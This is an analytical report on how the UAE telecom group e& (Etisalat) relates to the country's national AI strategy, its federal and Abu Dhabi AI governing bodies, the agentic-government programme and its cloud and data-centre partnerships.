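# e&amp; and the UAE's AI strategy, governing bodies and research institutions

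## What the 2031 strategy asks for and where e&amp; fits

e&amp; is a telecommunications and technology group with its head office in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It runs mobile and fixed networks at home, owns operators abroad, and sells cloud, cybersecurity and AI services to businesses and governments. The federal government controls it through a majority shareholding. The same government has had a national plan for artificial intelligence since 2017, the UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 (the 2031 strategy), and e&amp; has cited that plan when launching AI products. The plan itself gives e&amp; no task. A separate federal programme from 2026, which aims to put AI agents into everyday government work, does give it a role.

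### The company

The company started in 1976 as Etisalat, as the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan recounted in its fiftieth-anniversary article, *«اتصالات» بيوبيل ذهبي* (2026). It became e&amp; in February 2022. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy prime minister, launched the new brand and called it a "national champion", according to Arab News' *Etisalat unveils new identity as group looks to 'global future'* (2022). The "e" stood for the old connectivity business and the "&amp;" for what the group wanted to add, such as fintech, cloud and AI.

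In October 2026, the group went back to the name Etisalat. O'Grady (2026), in *Goodbye e&amp;; welcome back etisalat*, quotes a stock exchange filing in which the company ties the old name to "our ambition for the AI era", and says the reason for the reversal is not entirely clear. As a result, the company's AI announcements from 2022 to September 2026 use the name e&amp;, while the government's partner lists of November 2026 refer to the same company as Etisalat.

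When it rebranded in 2022, the group organised itself into four pillars: telecom, e& life, e& enterprise and e& capital (Al Arabiya English, 2022). The domestic telecom arm, e& UAE, had 16.3 million of the group's 244.7 million subscribers at the end of 2025 (e& UAE, 2026). e& life covers payments, digital banking and streaming, and e& capital is a venture investor. The arm most relevant to public-sector AI is e& enterprise, which sells cloud hosting, security and "AI-as-a-service" to companies and governments, according to RCR Wireless' *e& playing 4-D chess with its 'AI-forward, AI-first strategy'*. In 2025, the group had revenue of AED 72.9 billion (about US$20 billion) and net profit of AED 14.4 billion.

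The majority shareholder of e&amp;amp; is the Emirates Investment Authority, the federal government's sovereign wealth fund, as a July 2026 news report on Euronext noted. So when e&amp;amp; and a federal ministry make a joint announcement, the state is in some sense both parties.

Hatem Dowidar, chief executive since 2020, left at the end of March 2026. Masood M. Sharif Mahmood took over on 1 April and remained head of e& UAE. Unnamed people in the Euronext report described a change of strategy under him, with e& capital among the holdings under review. By the end of September the group had sold its whole Vodafone stake for US$5.95 billion and part of its stake in the app company Careem Technologies to Uber. On its investor page, *Financial Highlights* (etisalat group, 2026), the company presents the Careem sale as a sign of its focus on core businesses.

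### What the strategy contains

The government announced its vision for the strategy in October 2017, according to the entry in the OECD's policy database, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). The full text, the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, carries no date but must come from late 2018 or so, since it looks back on a summer camp in 2018 and forward to a summit in 2019. That is about four years before ChatGPT, and it shows: there is nothing in it about large language models or the chips that run them. The eight objectives, slightly shortened, are:

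1. Build a reputation as an AI destination.
2. Make priority sectors more competitive by deploying AI in them.
3. Develop a fertile ecosystem for AI companies.
4. Adopt AI across customer services to improve lives and government.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI will enable.
6. Bring world-leading research to work with target industries.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure that an AI test bed needs.
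8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The best-known number in the strategy, AED 335 billion (about US$91 billion) of extra growth, is an upper estimate rather than a target. The government's analysts took national statistics for each industry, assumed that automation would go as far as existing technology allowed, and calculated that output would rise by that amount, or 26%. The calculation isn't tied to a year, though the minister's foreword mentions the figure in the same sentence as the vision for 2031. The strategy also cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6% of GDP, which is based on yearly productivity growth. The analysts call the similarity between the two figures almost a coincidence. The figures are easy to confuse, and the difference matters below.

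Nobody seems to have formally evaluated progress on the strategy. In December 2025, the OECD entry still listed it as active, with no evaluation.

**Customer services (objective 4).** The customers here are people dealing with the state, so the objective is not about call centres, which would be a promising area for a telecom operator. A diagram elsewhere in the strategy and the OECD entry both use "government services" instead. One proposal is a programme of National AI Challenges, which would give funding, mentoring and data access to the best ideas from government, universities and private companies for problems such as obesity, road deaths and poor air quality. The other is to move key transactions (tax filings, applications, compliance checks, fines) onto digital platforms that can exchange data with one another. The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, with federal and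 local representatives from all the emirates, is responsible for working out where AI belongs in government and what infrastructure it needs. The objective sets no target for how many services should use AI, and no deadline.

**Data and infrastructure (objective 7).** This objective is about sharing data. It doesn't cover cables, data centres or computing capacity, where one would expect a telecom company to have a role. The government describes a shortage of open data, with 537 datasets released by the UAE, against 1,280 for Turkey and more than 10,000 for Canada. It proposes a data-sharing programme with one consistent standard, and a single secure system through which researchers and companies could use the data without exposing private information. Its models are Estonia's X-Road, which links government and private databases, and SURE, an Australian service that lets approved researchers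 work on health records in a controlled environment. The objective doesn't name a body to build the system, and it leaves data protection in companies to a consultative group under objective 8.

**Governance (objective 8).** The Council is also to review the national approach to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, study legislation abroad, and "ultimately" oversee the whole strategy. The international work goes to the AI Office, the staff of Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. The office was to prepare a second global roundtable on AI governance with UNESCO, the OECD and others, and to work with France towards an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Under a decision of June 2026, a new federal AI and Data Authority absorbs the office. The strategy gives oversight of implementation to the Council, while the OECD entry makes the AI Office responsible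 for implementation. These can be read as compatible, with the Council overseeing and the office executing, but the strategy describes implementation as a joint effort of local and federal entities and doesn't separate the two roles.

### What it assigns to telecom operators

The strategy doesn't mention Etisalat, telecom operators, telecom networks or data centres, so it assigns the operators nothing. It uses the word "network" mostly for the "AI Network" of objective 3, a group of researchers, industry experts and policy experts. Telecoms isn't among the priority sectors, which are resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity.

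Some passages in the strategy relate indirectly to e&amp;. The chart behind the AED 335 billion figure has a separate bar for information and communications technology. The government also promises to fund or broker pilot projects in the priority sectors, and private firms may propose them, so e&amp; enterprise could in principle have proposed a cybersecurity pilot through its security firm, Help AG. The strategy comes closest to e&amp; when it describes the country's "government-owned commercial sector" as a good place to try out governance, education and new products together. e&amp; belongs to that sector because of its shareholder, but the passage contains no requirements for companies in the sector.

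One can probably infer little from this about what the state wants from e&amp;, since a majority owner can make its wishes known through the board and nobody would expect to find them in a public strategy. But it does mean that the 2031 strategy can't have given e&amp; an obligation or a mandate, which matters when reading the company's own announcements.

### How e&amp; invokes the strategy

The clearest example is a release of 17 August 2026, in which e&amp; (2026) announced that e&amp; UAE had built agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out connected tasks with little supervision, into its business mobile and internet plans. Through a partnership with Core42, an Abu Dhabi cloud company, it also offered "Sovereign AI Compute", which provides access to graphics processors inside the UAE so that sensitive data stays in the country. Near the end of the release, the company cites PwC's forecast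 that AI will contribute about US$96 billion to the UAE economy by 2030 and writes that "this aligns with" the 2031 strategy.

Taken literally, the passage describes PwC's forecast, rather than the product, as aligned with the strategy. The US$96 billion is PwC's AED 353 billion converted into dollars, not the government's estimate of AED 335 billion. The release cites no objective, contract or public money. None of this makes the claim false, since the strategy does favour wider use of AI. But almost any AI product sold in the UAE would fit the strategy equally well, so the claim carries little information.

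The release is better evidence that e& UAE launched a product, though the details are narrower than the headline. The AI tools come with certain fixed internet plans, and mobile customers can take them "as an add on". The company does not say how many people use them.

Other e&amp; announcements from 2026 are vaguer. In its February results, the group wrote of supporting "national digital priorities" through partnerships, giving examples that ranged from help for small manufacturers to satellite links. In March, e&amp; UAE and Khalifa University published a white paper on 6G networks and spoke of making the UAE a global leader in research on AI-based connectivity, but their announcement doesn't cite the 2031 strategy.

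By contrast, e&amp; has a real duty to pay the federal government a royalty, a levy on telecom operators that is deducted from its profit alongside corporate tax. In the third quarter of 2026, the Ministry of Finance notified the group that the royalty regime would continue from January 2027 to the end of 2029. e&amp; also operates under a public telecom licence, which the federal telecom regulator, TDRA, renewed in the same quarter until 8 August 2046. e&amp; mentions no AI requirement in its summary of these two decisions for investors.

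### The 2026 turn to agentic AI in government

A government programme could give e& a defined role, which would be less than a duty but more than a slogan. The best candidate is the National Agentic AI Project, which aims to convert 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to operating models based on agentic AI within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, first announced this target in April 2026 (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, a deputy prime minister, restated it in a post on X in November (reproduced in Al Bayan, *حمدان بن محمد*, 2026).

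The deadline depends on when the two years began. Counting from the first announcement gives April 2028, but officials have kept repeating "two years" as the months pass. The state news agency WAM used the phrase in an August text carried by webindia123 (*UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). In October Al Olama spoke of "the next two years" (Khalil, *عمر العلماء*, 2026), and Sheikh Hamdan's post would extend the period to November 2028.

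The accounts also differ slightly on what is to be converted. WAM listed operations, services and tasks, while Al Olama said that AI agents would deliver half of federal services. His version sounds harder to meet, since a ministry could run on an "agentic" model while its staff still complete most transactions. The government could easily declare success on one reading but not on the other.

In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project with further targets. The government aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time for government operations by at least half, and run at least 90% of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. It also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. This is a large change from objective 4 of the 2031 strategy, which has the same general aim, because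 there are now numbers, a rough deadline, and a committee under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, to run the project.

Along with the strategy, the Cabinet endorsed FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can develop and run AI agents. The government named Etisalat as one of FedAI's 17 first partners. The others include the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and several related firms, American cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google Cloud, and du, the other UAE telecom operator, so e& has no exclusive position. According to Al Bayan, FedAI will host open models inside the country and give agencies a single gateway for viewing approved suppliers, available products and technical requirements. It is partly intended to give civil servants an alternative to the unregulated use of online AI tools.

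A second list gives e& a more specific role. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) names Etisalat as one of nine companies that will help train the 80,000 employees through courses, labs and specialist workshops. It is the only telecom operator among the nine, and seven of them, including e&, are also FedAI partners. This is the closest thing to an example of a funded programme, but Ata reports no budget and doesn't say whether the government pays the companies or they contribute the training themselves.

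e&amp; is listed as a FedAI partner, but here too there is no public account yet of which services it will supply, or of any agency that has chosen them. By contrast, one of the smaller partners promises its Arabic-language models in a statement included in Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

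## The public bodies that govern AI and their links to e&amp;

The UAE governs AI at two levels. Federal bodies make rules for the whole country, and each of the seven emirates also has its own government. e& has ties to both. The federal government controls the company and licenses its networks, and e&'s chairman sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council. Federal AI governance changed a lot in 2026, and law firms that advise companies in the UAE can't yet say who will enforce some of the rules.

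### Al Olama and the two federal councils

Omar Al Olama became the world's first AI minister in 2017, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026). He is a minister of state whose portfolio also covers the digital economy and remote work. Until 2026 he worked mainly through the AI Office.

The Cabinet formed the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence to oversee the use of AI in government departments and education. The Council seems to be the same body that the 2031 strategy calls the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council. According to the UAE Government's web portal, the Council's job is to propose policies, encourage research and promote cooperation between the public and private sectors. That last task would be a reason to talk to e&, but the portal's description names no companies. It also doesn't mention the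 AI and Data Authority, so it probably dates from before June 2026, and it's unclear how much of this work the Council still does.

The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development was called the Ministerial Development Council until April 2026. It reviews policies and legislation from all federal entities and oversees their performance. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy prime minister who launched the e& brand in 2022. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* (2026) presents the renaming as giving the country's AI plans "direct executive authority" at ministerial level. That may be too strong, since a new name doesn't add powers by itself, but the change suggests that AI will take up more of the council's time. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that by July the ministers were reviewing plans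 for agentic AI in government.

### The AI and Data Authority

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, approved the AI and Data Authority on 14 June 2026. Al Olama chairs the authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* says the aim is to bring public data, AI and digital government into "a single national ecosystem". The timing makes sense because a few days earlier the Cabinet had given every federal entity 90 days to choose, design and start building its own agentic AI service.

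The Authority takes over the whole of the AI Office and the UAE Data Office, a regulator that the government had announced but never got fully running. It also takes the digital government sector from the federal telecom regulator, the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA). The TDRA keeps its telecom work, including the licence under which e& operates.

Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) lists the Authority's functions fairly fully. The Authority will oversee the national AI strategy, propose policies, design digital government services and manage the government's data platforms. It will also set standards for AI and data, support cybersecurity and try to raise the digital economy's share of GDP. Most of these functions concern how the government runs itself, and the compliance work covers federal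 bodies rather than companies.

The new standards would therefore probably reach e& through its contracts. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (2026), by the law firm Al Tamimi, suggests that the Authority's work on government data may lead to more terms on data safeguards and cybersecurity in procurement contracts. e& enterprise would have to meet those terms in its government contracts.

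It is not settled whether the Authority can also regulate companies directly. Lawyers at Al Tamimi write that its practical importance depends on whether it gets powers to make rules, supervise and enforce, and on how it works with the regulators of individual sectors, emirates and free zones. The UAE has no standalone federal law on AI, so for now companies that build or sell AI systems must follow general laws, such as the cybercrime law, the penal code, the civil code and the data-protection rules.

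### What the TDRA still controls

For e&, the TDRA probably matters more than any of the bodies above, because it sets the conditions of the company's licence. The licences it renewed for e& and its rival du in August 2026 replace those of 2006 and contain more duties. Mohammed Al Ramsi, the TDRA's deputy director general for telecoms, described the main ones in a report that Al Bayan carried. The operators must route their international traffic over several land systems and submarine cables in different places, remove single points of failure, and regularly test their disaster recovery plans. They must also train Emirati staff who can restore the networks in an emergency. Other conditions cover service quality, access for competitors, roaming within the country, universal service and the protection of subscribers. The TDRA monitors whether the operators comply.

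The technology site tbreak (2026) counts "AI-readiness" among the new obligations, but none of the duties Al Ramsi described is about AI. The closest is a forecast by the TDRA's chairman, Talal Belhoul, that networks will gradually start to run themselves, with AI as part of the network. The full licences might contain more than the officials summarised. In its notice to investors, e& (2026) praises the TDRA's "progressive approach to regulation" and lists none of the conditions.

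### Connected devices and data protection

The split between the TDRA and the new Authority leaves a gap around the internet of things (IoT), connected devices such as smartwatches, meters, vehicles and sensors that send data over a network. The TDRA has been the main federal regulator of IoT. Companies that provide IoT services must register with it and obtain a certificate, according to Khan and Khan (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The law firm CMS says that breaking the TDRA's IoT policy counts as breaking telecom law, which can lead to fines or a suspended licence.

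In June 2026, however, the government didn't make clear who would write and enforce these rules in future. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the TDRA would handle connectivity and the Authority would handle data. But a single product can involve both. For instance, e& UAE has started a commercial service for low-power devices such as smartwatches on its 5G network. If a watch leaked its owner's health data through a badly secured connection, both regulators could claim the case, or each could leave it to the other.

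Data protection has had the same trouble for longer. The UAE's federal data-protection law came into force on 2 January 2022, but the government still hadn't issued the executive regulations it needs when Al Tamimi's lawyers wrote about the new Authority. Those regulations would settle matters such as when a company may process data, when it may send data abroad and how it must report a breach. Alkhaja, Jayousi and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Business In... 2026*, describe a UAE Data Office that can investigate complaints, audit companies, order them to comply and fine them. However, the Office never became fully operational, and Morgan Lewis' lawyers say that no supervisor has had a clear mandate over the private sector.

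They expect the Authority to finish the regulations and begin enforcing them, but warn that its work on AI and digital government could take priority in the early phase. They suggest that it learn from two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which have their own data-protection laws and commissioners who already issue decisions and sanctions.

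e& UAE holds data on many of the country's residents, but the details of the law it has to follow are missing, and it is unclear which office would hear a subscriber's complaint about how the company trained an AI system on customer data. Its telecom licence includes duties to protect subscribers, so the TDRA might be able to act in some cases.

### Contacts between Al Olama's office and e&

The clearest public contact between Al Olama and e& is a panel at COP28, the UN climate summit in Dubai, in December 2023. According to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2023), Al Olama discussed AI and climate change with Hatem Dowidar, then e&'s chief executive, and Achim Steiner, the head of UNDP. Al Olama spoke about the 2031 strategy and said the benefits of AI shouldn't go only to a few. Dowidar said AI was important for e&'s plan to reach net-zero emissions, and noted that both "the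 UAE Ministry of AI" and e& belonged to the AI Governance Alliance, a World Economic Forum group that promotes responsible AI.

This was a panel conversation at a conference. UNDP reports no agreement between the minister and the company, and no formal role for e& in his office's work. Membership of the same alliance doesn't create either one. Dowidar has since left e&, so any personal connection may not have carried over to his successor. The minister and the company may well have had other contacts, since he is responsible for the digital economy and e& is the country's largest telecom group, but the panel is weak evidence that either influenced the other.

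e& has two formal roles in federal AI policy, as a FedAI partner and as a trainer of federal employees. Both come from the agentic AI project, which Al Gergawi's committee runs. According to e& UAE, the Cyber Security Council, another federal body, has endorsed a cloud platform that e& built with Amazon Web Services. The government hasn't announced that the Authority will run FedAI, but if the Authority runs it, Al Olama's office would become something like a customer of e&.

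### Abu Dhabi's AI council

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) is a government body of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also president of the UAE, created it by law on 22 January 2024 as ruler of Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office said the council's job was to develop and carry out policies and strategies for "research, infrastructure and investments" in AI and advanced technology in the emirate. It therefore has no evident authority over federal ministries or Dubai, and it doesn't license telecom operators.

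In October 2026 the state news agency, in a report carried by Al Bayan, called the council Abu Dhabi's supreme authority for AI projects, investment and research. At its meeting on 6 October, the council discussed the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, research, recruitment and open-source AI models. It also reviewed the emirate's plan for its government to become the first in the world to run fully on AI by 2027.

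The council began with six people, including the chairman and vice-chairman. Sheikh Mohamed reconstituted it on 12 February 2025, according to Akin Gump's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). He kept all six and added Ahmed Mubarak bin Nawi Al Mazrouei, Sultan Ahmed Al Jaber and Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi. A further resolution added Humaid Obaid Abushibs and Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, bringing the total to eleven, and made Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak secretary general. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement of that change is undated, but The Tribune reported it on 23 October 2025 in *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence, Advanced Technology Council* (2025).

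These six have served since the start, and are listed with some of the posts that Middle East AI News gave for them in 2024 and 2025. Some posts may have changed since.

| Member | Position on the AIATC | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Chairman | National security adviser; chairman of G42 and of several state investment groups |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Vice-chairman | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi; chairman of its Executive Council |
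| Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Chief executive of the state investor Mubadala; chairman of MBZUAI's trustees |
| Jassem Mohamed Bu Ataba Al Zaabi | Member | Chairman of e& and of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance |
| Faisal Abdulaziz Al Bannai | Member | Secretary general of ATRC; chairman of the defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Group chief executive of G42 |

### Al Zaabi's two posts

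Al Zaabi, the chairman of e&, has been on the council from the beginning. As of February 2025, he also chaired the Department of Finance, was a trustee of MBZUAI and sat on the board of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that focuses on AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council*. A year earlier, the same outlet listed him as vice-chairman of the UAE's central bank as well. e& still named him as its chairman in February 2026.

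e& does not have a seat on the AIATC. The ruler appoints members by name, and the published resolutions don't list a company for any of them. If Al Zaabi left e&, nothing suggests that the company could send its next chairman in his place. e& also can't send its chief executive when Al Zaabi is away, as a corporate member of a trade body could.

His job at the Department of Finance seems to explain his appointment better, since the council deals with public investment. When he first joined, Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) listed his finance, central bank and university posts but didn't mention e&.

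A personal seat can still be useful to a company. Al Zaabi chairs e&'s board with knowledge gained at the council, and he presumably brings knowledge of e& to the council. The seat therefore gives e& a well-informed chairman and perhaps a sympathetic listener on the council. That is less influence than a vote would give it, and it is hard to measure from outside.

### Coordination and conflicts of interest

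When the council was new, Middle East AI News argued for close coordination. Abu Dhabi's state funds had all sharply increased their focus on technology, it said, so it made sense to fold that spending into the emirate's development policy, and the council brought decisions closer to the ruler and the Executive Council. Its writer added that Abu Dhabi had to present itself abroad as a potential partner rather than an opponent, which required close alignment with foreign policy.

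This is a good argument for coordinating policy and spending, but a weaker one for giving company heads a seat, because a council could consult Peng Xiao without making him a member. Still, having them as members could plausibly help, because the people who would have to build a data centre or a model could point out early that a plan won't work.

The writer didn't address the objection that members may shape policies that benefit their own organisations. At its October 2026 meeting, for example, the council discussed support for open-source models with Al Bannai present. He runs ATRC, the parent of TII, which releases its Falcon models with downloadable weights. Peng Xiao and Sheikh Tahnoon are in a similar position when the council discusses infrastructure, because G42's subsidiary Core42 sells it. In its announcements, the Abu Dhabi Media Office didn't mention any rule requiring members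 to step aside when the council discusses their own organisations, though the founding law might contain one.

The conflict of interest looks serious for G42, because its chairman leads the AIATC and its chief executive is a member. The council seat matters less for e&, because the AIATC doesn't regulate the company, its majority shareholder is federal, and no project for e& appears in the council's announcements.

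Al Zaabi's roles at e& and the Department of Finance could be the more awkward combination. The emirate's government wants to run entirely on AI by 2027, so it will have to buy a lot of technology, and e& enterprise is a possible seller. Al Zaabi would then chair both the supplier's parent company and the department responsible for the emirate's finances. That overlap is a reason to want published tenders and recusal rules, which would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it isn't evidence that he has favoured e&.

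### The rules e& sets itself

The UAE has no federal AI law, so much of the day-to-day control over e&'s AI systems is left to e& itself. On 22 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, e& and IBM announced a system for governing them, based on IBM's product watsonx.governance. According to IBM (2025), the system starts with a central inventory of e&'s AI models, which lets managers see which models are running and trace each one from development to retirement. Software then monitors each model in real time and reports its performance, its risk score and whether it complies with the rules that e& has set or must follow.

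The system checks for problems such as bias, where a model treats some groups of people unfairly, and drift, where a model gets worse because the world has changed since its training. For example, a model that predicts which customers will miss a payment could drift after prices change. Early warning would let e& staff retrain the model or switch it off. The company also wants to use the system to track the return on its AI spending.

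IBM wrote mostly about what the platform would do. In its results a year later, e& listed the platform among its 2025 launches, so it apparently went into operation. The company didn't say how many models it had added to the inventory, how often the monitoring had found a problem, or what staff did about it. Dena Almansoori, e&'s chief AI and data officer, spoke of "setting the global benchmark" for AI governance, but readers can't judge that without these details.

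IBM mentioned no independent audit. It can't really act as the auditor, because it sells the software and its consultants help design the workflows and performance measures. The closest thing to an outside check is the Dubai AI Seal, a rating from the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which gave e& its highest tier, "S-Class", in 2025. But e& didn't explain what the centre examined, so the rating isn't evidence that an outside body has tested the IBM system. e& enterprise's OneCloud platform also has two international security certifications, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27017, but those standards cover how a company protects information, not whether its models are biased.

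## e&amp; as network carrier and data-centre partner

AI services run on processors in data centres, and e& often relies on other companies for both. In a partnership from July 2026, Core42 supplies the computing, while e& UAE supplies the connection and looks after the customer. e& owned 40% of Khazna, the UAE's largest data-centre operator, until it sold the stake in 2025.

### One request from a ministry

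Suppose a civil servant wants an AI model to summarise a long tender document, and the ministry rents its computing through Sovereign AI Compute, the joint service of e& UAE and Core42. In simplified form, the request travels like this:

1. An application on the ministry's own computers packages the question and the document. The ministry controls this part, including who may use the application.
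2. The package leaves the building on a private link, which is capacity that e& UAE sets aside for the ministry so that its traffic stays off the public internet. e& UAE operates the link as part of its national network.
3. The link ends at a data centre inside the UAE, where Core42 runs the processors. A language model on those processors reads the document and writes the summary. The two companies haven't named the building or its owner.
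4. The summary returns over the same link to the civil servant's screen.

The carrier adds little speed. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 150 km away takes around 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 60 milliseconds for one 6,000 km away. The model may need several seconds to write the summary, so the civil servant wouldn't notice the difference.

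Capacity matters more when a ministry moves a lot of data. Copying 10 terabytes of its own records to train a model further would take about 22 hours at one gigabit per second and just over two hours at ten. A private link also reduces the number of companies that handle the traffic and makes the traffic harder to attack from the internet. But the link protects data only in transit, and the model normally has to work on unencrypted text, so the ministry must trust Core42 as well as e&.

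### The Core42 partnership

e& (2026) announced the partnership on 20 July and described Sovereign AI Compute as its first joint product. Core42 contributes its AI cloud. e& UAE contributes the connection, its relationships with local customers and professional services. The companies split the support, because Core42's own staff also help customers set up their systems. A ministry that wants the service contacts its e& UAE account manager, and both parts come under one commercial arrangement.

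The stated terms are attractive but general. Customers don't have to buy equipment, their data stays in the UAE, and they pay no egress fees, which many cloud companies charge for moving data out. Free egress makes it cheaper for a ministry to switch suppliers later. e& UAE also sells GPU Connect, a package that combines the processors (GPUs) with its own connection.

e& and Core42 gave no figures for the number of processors, the price or the customers. They described the hardware as "heterogeneous accelerators", meaning more than one type of chip, without naming the types. Nor did they publish a guaranteed level of uptime or explain who compensates a customer when a request fails somewhere between the two companies. Customers can order the service, but there is no public evidence yet of how many have done so.

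A ministry with good engineers could probably buy computing directly from Core42 and order an ordinary private line separately. For other ministries, a single contract covering both has some value, and e& already has the customers. The *Etisalat Group Financial Report Q2 2025* (2025) puts the amount that federal ministries and local bodies owed e& at AED 1.4 billion, after an allowance for doubtful debts. Those debts are for telecom services, not AI, but they help explain what Core42 gains from the partnership.

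### Khazna: from part-owner to tenant

e& used to have a share in the buildings too. In October 2021 the company, then still called Etisalat, and G42 signed a binding agreement to combine twelve data centres under Khazna Data Centers, according to w.media's *Khazna Data Centers welcomes new investors as e& exits* (2025). G42 was to hold 60% and Etisalat 40%. Data Center Dynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers* adds that Khazna had originally belonged to Mubadala and that it grew from about twelve data centres in 2022 to 30 by the time of the sale.

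In February 2025, e& told the Abu Dhabi stock exchange that it would sell its whole stake in Khazna to G42 for AED 8 billion (US$2.2 billion) and use the money to reduce debt (AGBI, *UAE telco e& earns $1.4bn from Khazna stake sale*, 2025). On 26 March, e& announced that the sale was complete. According to e&, the buyers paid in cash and it made a gain of AED 5.1 billion before royalty and tax. The gain was almost a third of e&'s profit before royalty and tax for the first half of 2025.

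The February statement named G42 as the buyer, but e& (2025) wrote in its half-year results that it had sold the stake "to G42 and Khazna". Khazna may have bought back some of its own shares. G42 remained the majority shareholder, and two investment firms, MGX of Abu Dhabi and Silver Lake of the United States, joined as minority shareholders, according to Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors*.

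So e& is no longer an owner of Khazna. In its stock-market disclosure, which Reddy reported in the newspaper Aletihad, e& said that it would remain a "major tenant". It may still own smaller facilities in the UAE, since every telecom operator has buildings full of network equipment, but its half-year accounts don't list data centres separately. Abroad, e& enterprise owns GlassHouse, a cloud provider based in Türkiye that it bought in August 2024 for US$57.8 million, according to e&'s *Report and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025*.

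The sale was defensible because data centres need a lot of capital and a telecom company can rent space in them. But it left e& more dependent on G42, which controls both e&'s landlord, Khazna, and its computing supplier, Core42. G42 could also approach ministries without e&, and its chairman leads Abu Dhabi's AI council. G42 would find it hard to copy e&'s national network and thousands of existing customer relationships, but du could also offer a private link.

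### Three other platforms

e&'s largest deal with a published value is with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. On 15 October 2024 the two companies announced an agreement worth more than US$1 billion over six years, or about US$170 million a year. Amazon (2024) didn't say who pays whom. e& planned to use AWS to modernise its own platforms, such as the Careem app and the streaming service Starzplay, so a good part of the sum is probably e&'s spending on cloud services rather than investment in new data centres.

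The companies also planned to jointly sell cloud services to governments and regulated industries such as health and finance. They would build AI applications for these customers using Amazon Bedrock, which gives access to models from several developers through one interface. The agreement included training thousands of people in cloud technology and AI.

A year later, at the Dubai technology fair GITEX, e& enterprise (2025) announced a platform with the American companies Intel and Dell. The platform is only for inference, which means running trained models. Intel supplies its Gaudi 3 processors and the software that connects applications to the models, Dell supplies the surrounding infrastructure, and e& enterprise operates the platform. Customers can choose among several open-source language models and run them on their own premises or in the cloud.

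e& enterprise described the platform as built for "real-time, high-volume" work, but also as particularly suitable for pilots and early deployments. The second description is the safer guide to its use in October 2025. The company named no customer and gave no capacity.

The third platform is for the most sensitive work. On 21 May 2026 e& UAE, the federal Cyber Security Council and the company Open Innovation AI launched the UAE Sovereign AI Platform for national security bodies, critical infrastructure and classified government systems. e& (2026) said organisations could start joining that day. The Council contributes the governance and security rules, e& UAE provides the infrastructure and connections, and Open Innovation AI supplies the software. Models and agents are supposed to be checked under a security framework before an organisation puts them into a sensitive system, and monitoring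 continues afterwards.

The partners are targeting "air-gapped" environments. Strictly speaking, an air-gapped system has no connection to any outside network, so e& UAE couldn't serve it with the kind of link in the ministry example. It would have to install equipment inside the customer's site or build a closed network for that customer alone. The partners didn't say which they meant, and they named no chip maker or customer. The Council's involvement gives the platform official backing, but it isn't an independent test, because the Council helped to launch the platform.

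The table includes the Core42 service for comparison.

| Platform | Hardware | Software | Customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS agreement, October 2024 | AWS owns and operates it | AWS services; models from several developers | On AWS machines; customers choose the region |
| Intel and Dell platform, October 2025 | Intel and Dell make it; e& enterprise operates it | Intel software; open-source models | In the UAE, on the customer's site or in the cloud |
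| UAE Sovereign AI Platform, May 2026 | e& UAE supplies the infrastructure; chip maker undisclosed | Open Innovation AI | On "UAE-controlled infrastructure" |
| Sovereign AI Compute, July 2026 | Core42 operates it; chip makers undisclosed | Core42's cloud; customers can train and run models | In the UAE, on Core42 machines |

### What "sovereign" covers

All four sellers use the word "sovereign", but their offers differ widely and share only a promise about where data can stay. The Cyber Security Council's platform goes furthest. Its partners say that local engineers designed and built the complete software stack in the UAE, including the software that assigns work to processors, runs the models and controls the agents. The stack doesn't include the processors themselves, and the UAE doesn't produce advanced AI chips.

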